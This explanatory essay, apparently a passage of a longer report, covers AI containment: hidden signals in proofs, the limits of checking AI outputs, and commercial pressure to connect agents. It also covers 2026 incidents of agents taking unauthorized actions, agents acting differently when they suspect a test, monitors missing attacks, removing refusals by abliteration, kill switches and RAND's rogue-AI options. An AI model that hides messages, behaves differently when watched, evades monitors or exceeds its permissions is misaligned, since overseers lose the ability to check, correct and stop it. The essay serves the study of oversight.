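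This is possible because a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the genie chooses one. If a proof contains 100 places where two steps could come in either order, it has 2<sup>100</sup> valid versions. By choosing among them, the genie could convey 100 bits, enough for about a dozen letters. As Christiano explained in an earlier post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, an AI doesn't have this freedom if a question has a single correct answer that people can verify. For example, it can give or withhold the prime factors of 8,051, but it can't choose different ones.

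His first remedy was to keep the proof secret, even from the person who asked for it. The filter would check the proof and report only whether the genie had succeeded. It would always report after exactly ten minutes, so that the genie couldn't send a signal through the timing. That is enough for some purposes, since an engineer who relies on a theorem may only need to know that it's true.

Mathematicians usually want the proof as well, so Christiano looked for a way to recover it from yes-or-no answers. The owner would ask one genie after another whether a proof of a given length exists, starting with the shortest length. Once a genie had found one, the owner would ask whether any proof of that length begins with a 0, then ask about each following digit in turn. The result would be the first proof in a fixed order, so no genie would have picked it. With more sophisticated mathematics, about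 80 questions would be enough for a proof a trillion digits long.

The method assumes that each genie will answer truthfully, because the owner destroys any genie that fails to find a proof and releases the others into a world where they can't affect people. Commenters argued that the genies might cooperate without any contact, by predicting what the others would do and withholding every proof that didn't suit them. Christiano eventually added a note saying, "This scheme doesn't work at all." The filter would still reject every false proof, but he had been trying to guarantee that the genie would have no influence over which correct proof came out, which is harder.

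A coded threat in a proof is a remote worry with current AI systems. A more ordinary problem is that people can't do much with a result until they understand it. Clark writes that automated researchers are producing results that humans have to understand. If mathematicians ask the AI to explain its proof, they are back to reading its prose, and Lean can't check whether the explanation is fair.

### Where checking runs out

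Most of the things people want from a powerful AI are harder to check than a proof.

| What the AI supplies | How people can check it | What the check could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prime factors of a number | Multiply them and confirm that each is prime | Nothing important, since there is only one correct answer |
| A formal proof | Run it through a proof assistant | A difference between the formal claim and what people meant |
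| A computer program | Test it, or prove that it has certain properties | Behavior that the tests and proofs don't cover |
| A new drug | Try it on animals and then on people | Harm that appears years later or in people unlike those in the trial |
| Advice on which project to fund | Ask other advisers and wait for the results | How the rejected projects would have turned out |

Suppose the greenhouse owner asks a boxed AI for a new program to run the timer, with a proof that it never opens a valve for more than ten minutes at a time. Even if the proof is correct, the program could still drown the plants by opening the valve for nine minutes out of every ten, because the owner asked for proof of the wrong property. This mistake is easy to spot and correct, but such mistakes are harder to catch in a program with thousands of possible behaviors, because somebody has to think of every property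 that matters.

Proof assistants also can't directly check physical inventions such as materials or drugs. A proof can cover a mathematical model of a drug, but people still have to test whether the model correctly predicts what the drug does in the body. Trials take years, which removes much of the time saved by an AI that can design a drug in an afternoon, so there will be pressure to shorten them.

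Yudkowsky and Soares expect checking to fail for this kind of work. They compare verifying a superintelligence's invention to studying a machine from an advanced alien race that has a strong reason to trick us. People would have to show that the invention does what the AI promised "and nothing else". A test can confirm that a new battery stores energy, but if nobody knows what to look for, it can't easily rule out that the battery also does something harmful after five years.

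That comparison is fair for a superintelligence that is trying to deceive people, but it doesn't make checking useless. People could accept only designs that specialists fully understand. They would lose some of the AI's best ideas but keep many good ones, because a design can be hard to invent and easy to understand afterwards. It's hard to say how much they would lose. If the most valuable designs are also the hardest to understand, Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the cases that matter most, and commercial pressure would push people to accept those designs anyway.

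An AI could also influence people by choosing what to tell them. Suppose it knows ten correct ways to make a factory more efficient and mentions only the three that make the factory more dependent on AI. All three would pass an accuracy check, so a reviewer could notice the problem only if they knew about the other seven.

### Can a program do the checking?

Alice could use a program to check whether the AI's programs are safe to run, but Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no such checker can be right about every program. A checker that was always right could also be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes, and no program can do that in every case.

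Suppose a program goes through the even numbers, starting at 4, and looks for one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. If it finds one, it opens every valve and floods the greenhouse. The program is harmful only if such a number exists, so a perfect checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which says that none does. Mathematicians have studied the conjecture since 1742.

A perfect checker is impossible because a programmer can replace the search with any other computation, and Turing's proof shows that no checker can settle every question of this kind. If the search were the only hard case, somebody could settle the conjecture and add the answer to the checker.

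The theorem applies to a procedure that has to handle all possible programs, so people may still be able to tell whether a particular program is harmful. As Alfonseca and colleagues note, Turing's result means that people can't predict whether *every* program will finish, but it still allows them to predict this for some programs. For example, a program that averages a list of humidity readings and then stops is easy to analyze.

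The busy beaver, an example in their paper, shows how much progress people can make on particular cases. It is the program that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all programs of a given size for a very simple computer. No general procedure can decide whether a program is a busy beaver. The 2021 paper mentions about 40 programs of one small size that nobody had yet proved would run forever. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled every program of that size with a computer-checked proof. The next size up is much harder, and the difficulty grows without limit.

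A practical checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know". If Alice runs only the programs that the checker can show to be harmless, it doesn't have to be right about the others. She will miss some harmless programs, perhaps including the Goldbach one. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes this arrangement because it requires a control strategy to let the AI act whenever there is no reason to predict harm. A developer who cares more about safety than about using every program doesn't need to meet that condition.

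Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and that this usually works out well enough. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, because a hostile AI might deliberately write programs that are hard to check, which most programmers don't do. But as long as Alice kept to her rule, an AI that wrote only programs its checker couldn't understand would get none of them approved.

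Defining harm is a larger practical problem. The theorem assumes that people have already defined it precisely enough for a computer, and shows that perfect checking would be impossible even then. For a timer program, "never opens the valves for more than an hour a day" may be a good enough definition of harmless, but nobody has a comparable definition for advice on how to run a country.

The proof also relies on isolation. Alfonseca and colleagues treat the computation at the start of the combined program as harmless because a computation cut off from the outside world can't hurt anyone. The harm comes from a separate operation, which they assume a superintelligence could carry out. A boxed AI that only displays text can't open the valves itself, so whether Alice understands the instructions she is following and is free to refuse matters more than whether a perfect harm checker could exist.

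## Can AI be kept offline when its value depends on being connected?

Alice's AI only displays text for somebody else to act on, but many customers want an AI that acts for them. The greenhouse owner, for example, would rather have an agent that orders the pump and resets the timer. So a company has a good reason to sell AI without the barriers it builds in its laboratory.

### Why companies connect their AI

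In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that can read a customer's email and use the web makes more money than one that can't. Microsoft and Apple already promote AI that sees people's email, photos and calendars, and smaller companies connect each new model to every tool they can. This creates far more activity than people could monitor. Skeptics used to tell Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom, and that developers would keep it in a box and let only trained, suspicious gatekeepers talk to it, an idea the two now call quaint.

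Yudkowsky and Soares add that a company that kept its AI tightly confined would lose to a more reckless competitor. Suppose two companies sell assistants to greenhouse owners. If both keep their assistants offline, each earns $3 million a year, and if both connect them, each earns $5 million. If only one connects, it earns $9 million and the other earns $1 million, so each company earns more by connecting, whatever the other does.

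Now suppose each company's connected assistants also do $3 million of damage a year. If strangers bear the cost, as Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police did in 2026, the companies' profits don't change. If the companies had to pay, connecting would leave them with $2 million each, less than if both had stayed offline. But each would still make more by connecting, keeping $6 million instead of $3 million if its rival stayed offline, and $2 million instead of $1 million if its rival connected. Keeping both offline would require either an agreement that both could trust or a damage bill of more than $6 million for each company that connected.

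In August 2026 Anthropic similarly distinguished between a company putting safety ahead of speed in its own decisions and an arrangement across the whole industry. It said an industry-wide arrangement requires verifiable coordination between governments and companies, and it wanted the industry to adopt a lawful one as soon as possible.

Companies do sometimes give up time and revenue for security, so the commercial argument can be overstated. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. After the summer's incidents it also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and offering some models to selected partners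 first, "but neither is stopping." None of these measures took an existing product offline.

### Isolating development but not products

A company can isolate a model during training and testing even if it plans to connect the finished product. By October 2026, OpenAI had chosen to do this for training and Anthropic for its internal evaluations. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI companies are making every effort to connect their AIs to the internet still fairly describes the products, but no longer everything that happens before release.

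Isolation is less of a sacrifice at this stage because no customer is waiting for the agent to buy a pump. The company loses research time, which matters when it is racing competitors, but that is easier to accept than losing customers.

Keeping a model offline until release only postpones the connection. A model that has never dealt with strangers may start dealing with millions of them on the day it is released. The offline period protects those people only if the developer learns enough from it to fix the model, restrict it or decide against releasing it. That depends on how well offline tests predict what the model will do online.

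### What offline tests can miss

A live website can change its layout overnight, require a phone number or have staff who reply to messages. Testers can simulate all of this in a saved copy, but only if they think of it. The agents that tried to organize a party in San Francisco, for example, kept getting stuck on websites that required them to prove they were human. An offline test with simpler sign-up forms would have made those agents look more capable than they were.

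A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Suppose an agent exceeds its instructions in 2 of every 100 real tasks, and recognizes half of its test tasks as tests. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, the testers will see a rate of only 1 in 100. But it might exceed its instructions more often in a test because nobody can get hurt. If it does so in 10 of every 100 tasks that it recognizes as tests, the testers will see a rate of 6 in 100. They can't work out the rate in real tasks from either result unless they know how often the agent recognized the test and how that changed its behavior.

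Anthropic explains that cybersecurity tests commonly include realistic details, so a model that finds a realistic-looking company can't conclude that the company is real. In one of the incidents Anthropic reported in July, Mythos 5 at first reasoned correctly that publishing its harmful package on the real internet would be wrong. It then wrongly concluded that its surroundings were staged, partly because the computer's clock showed the year 2026. The clock was right, but a model learns from text written before its release, so it may well mistake the true date for a fake one.

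A live connection would make some tests more realistic, but it wouldn't help much in finding rare behavior. If an agent does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it, online or offline. A million customer tasks would produce about ten cases. Releasing a model to a few partners first is a sensible compromise, since the developer can study real use while exposing fewer people to the model's mistakes.

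The developers and evaluators haven't settled on an answer. In its July report, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to tests against its risks. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since made offline testing the default, so anyone who wants internet access for a test has to justify it.

That seems right for hacking tests, where an agent may need outside tools but seldom needs to contact strangers. A live connection is easier to justify when testers want to know how an agent treats real websites and people. Even then, they can run the offline version first and fix the problems they find, so the live test is shorter and easier to supervise.

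### Who decides about a downloaded model?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer keep the model offline. Each person who downloads the model decides whether to connect it to the internet, which tools to give it and whether to monitor it. Even if 99,999 of 100,000 users run their copies in a sandbox, the remaining user can give theirs a browser and a bank card.

Restrictions built into the model don't solve this problem, because users can remove them. They may even alter the weights so that the model stops refusing requests, a technique called abliteration. A developer could make offline use a condition of its license, but would have trouble finding out who had broken it, let alone stopping them.

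Open weights also make strict isolation easier for people who want it. A hospital can run an open-weight model on a computer with no outside connection and keep its patients' records in the building, whereas customers of a model like Claude normally have to send their text to servers that somebody else controls. But publishing the weights lets reckless users be more reckless too, and they matter more for containment because the damage they cause may fall on other people.

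Isolation inside the leading companies therefore helps only for a while, because open models tend to catch up within months.

### What the Paris Call asks for

The Paris Call, a voluntary declaration of November 9, 2026, doesn't require anyone to isolate an AI system and includes no commitment to protect model weights from theft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and names nine governments, including those of France, the UK, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

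The most relevant promise is about stopping an AI rather than confining it. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. This excludes downloaded copies, which no developer controls. On open weights, they only acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety. Stronger wording might have been hard to agree on, since the signatories include Mistral AI, which publishes the weights of many of its models, and Hugging Face, which distributes other developers' models.

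Other commitments could help indirectly. The signatories promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, so a country could require isolation for certain tests through its standards. Governments also recognize that the law needs to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. In the greenhouse example, such a law would make the companies pay for the damage instead of strangers.

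The declaration also calls for sharing information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and warning signs of serious harm. Anthropic's experience suggests this can work. It found its own break-ins only because OpenAI's public disclosure prompted it to look.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration because it lacks enforcement power, and noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. These absences matter because a company that fears losing to its rivals will find it harder to accept limits that some of them haven't accepted.

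### Disconnecting power stations instead

Another approach is to leave the AI online and disconnect whatever it could damage most. Lee proposed this for power plants in 2023. In *The Galactica option*, Sloan (2026) argues for it more broadly, for electricity substations, cars and home refrigerators. The name presumably comes from *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series in which an old warship survives a cyberattack because its computers aren't networked. Sloan thinks people put many devices online only because they could, and that the danger from tireless AI hackers now often far outweighs the benefits.

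Keeping a substation offline protects it from every attacker who needs a network to reach it, including a downloaded AI model whose developer can't control how it is used. It also depends less on AI companies resisting commercial pressure, because a substation can do its main job, passing electricity along, without the public internet, whereas an agent that books travel is of little use without it.

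But substation owners have commercial reasons to connect their equipment too. If engineers can check a hundred substations from one office, the owner doesn't have to send somebody to each one. A private network could keep some of this convenience, but a single mistaken link to the internet would undo the protection, much as one did in Anthropic's tests. Sloan's estimate that an air gap makes a system about 1,000 times as secure is an impression rather than a measurement, and Sloan admits that even an air gap isn't foolproof.

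Disconnection also wouldn't have helped most of the victims in 2026. Hugging Face exists to share files online, and the Philadelphia police put up a web form so that the public could send them messages. Organizations like these need other defenses. Disconnection makes the most sense for equipment that could hurt many people if it failed and that staff can still run by hand, as Ukrainian utility workers did to restore power in 2015.

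### Stopping an AI after it escapes

If prevention fails, people have to find the AI and stop it. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, an article posted on US congressman Ted Lieu's website on August 6, 2026, pointed to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), no single switch can shut AI off, so companies are building several smaller ones.

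OpenAI eventually wants to shut systems down automatically when a severe problem occurs. This would be faster than waiting for a person to read an alert, but a false alarm could stop legitimate work, and automatic shutdown doesn't help if the monitor misses the problem. In Anthropic's tests, described in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, its monitor missed 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials. It caught 8 every time and the other 12 in only some trials.

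Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the passwords and other credentials an agent needs for its work. An operator can use it to stop one request, one agent or a whole company's account. This is practical because an agent without accounts can't do much to other people's systems. But the switch presumably can't cancel a password the agent has found somewhere else, and OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed logins.

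In 2024, the Center for a New American Security made a more ambitious proposal to build AI chips that run only with valid authorization. Withdrawing the authorization could stop an AI even on a computer whose owner didn't know it was there. The countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to put the mechanism in every such chip, and engineers would have to make it hard to bypass. The mechanism wouldn't affect chips that people already own, including those in cheap household devices.

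Governments might also lose time finding out whose AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* describes a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to know who was behind the attack to decide how to respond internationally. After the real attack on Hugging Face, even OpenAI took a week to recognize its own agents. During that week, a government might have wrongly blamed another country.

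### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considered a much worse case, in which a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. Vermeer looked for measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice.

| Option | Why it might fail | Side effects |
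| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploding nuclear weapons in space, to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses | Buildings shield computers to an unknown degree, and a global effect would probably take hundreds of explosions | Widespread damage to electricity and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the global internet | Its many routes have no central switch, and the AI might find others | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services |
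| Releasing specialized AI to compete with the rogue AI for computers, or to find and delete it | The rogue AI might be more capable | People might lose control of the second AI too |

An internet shutdown could slow the rogue AI's spread but wouldn't remove it from computers it had already reached, and people would have to organize the removal without the internet. Vermeer thinks using specialized AI against it is more promising, partly because operators could give the specialized AI whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI might have to find computing power wherever it could. However, a specialized AI independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might also be able to escape its operators' control.

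Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, so preventing a crisis is essential, and that countries should plan together before one happens. The paper assumes an AI that can survive without people to maintain its hardware, and it deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, so it doesn't show that every escaped AI would be unstoppable. Vermeer expects local measures to do less collateral damage when people know where the AI is running. They would suit the agents of 2026 far better, since those agents depended on their developers' servers.

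In a more hopeful companion argument from RAND, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest that even a superintelligence would face limits set by mathematics and physics, and that engineers could build defenses on those limits. For example, two people exchanging secret messages could, among other precautions, use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and never reused. A three-letter coded message could then equally well mean YES, NOT or CAT, depending on the key, so an AI without the key couldn't work out which was meant, however intelligent it was.

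The AI could still try to persuade someone to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring several people to act together. If an AI had a 20% chance of persuading each of three people, and their decisions were independent, it would persuade all three only 0.8% of the time. But their decisions may not be independent. If one argument worked equally well on all three, the chance of persuading them all could stay close to 20%.

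Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each barrier to take the AI time and effort to get past and to make it easier to detect, so that people can respond. They don't expect any barrier to be perfect. Critics object that human attackers have already beaten many of the proposed safeguards, including air gaps, and that installing better ones throughout the world's infrastructure could take years. A one-time pad can protect a water company's messages well, but the company also has to protect its pumps, its suppliers and the staff who know how everything works.
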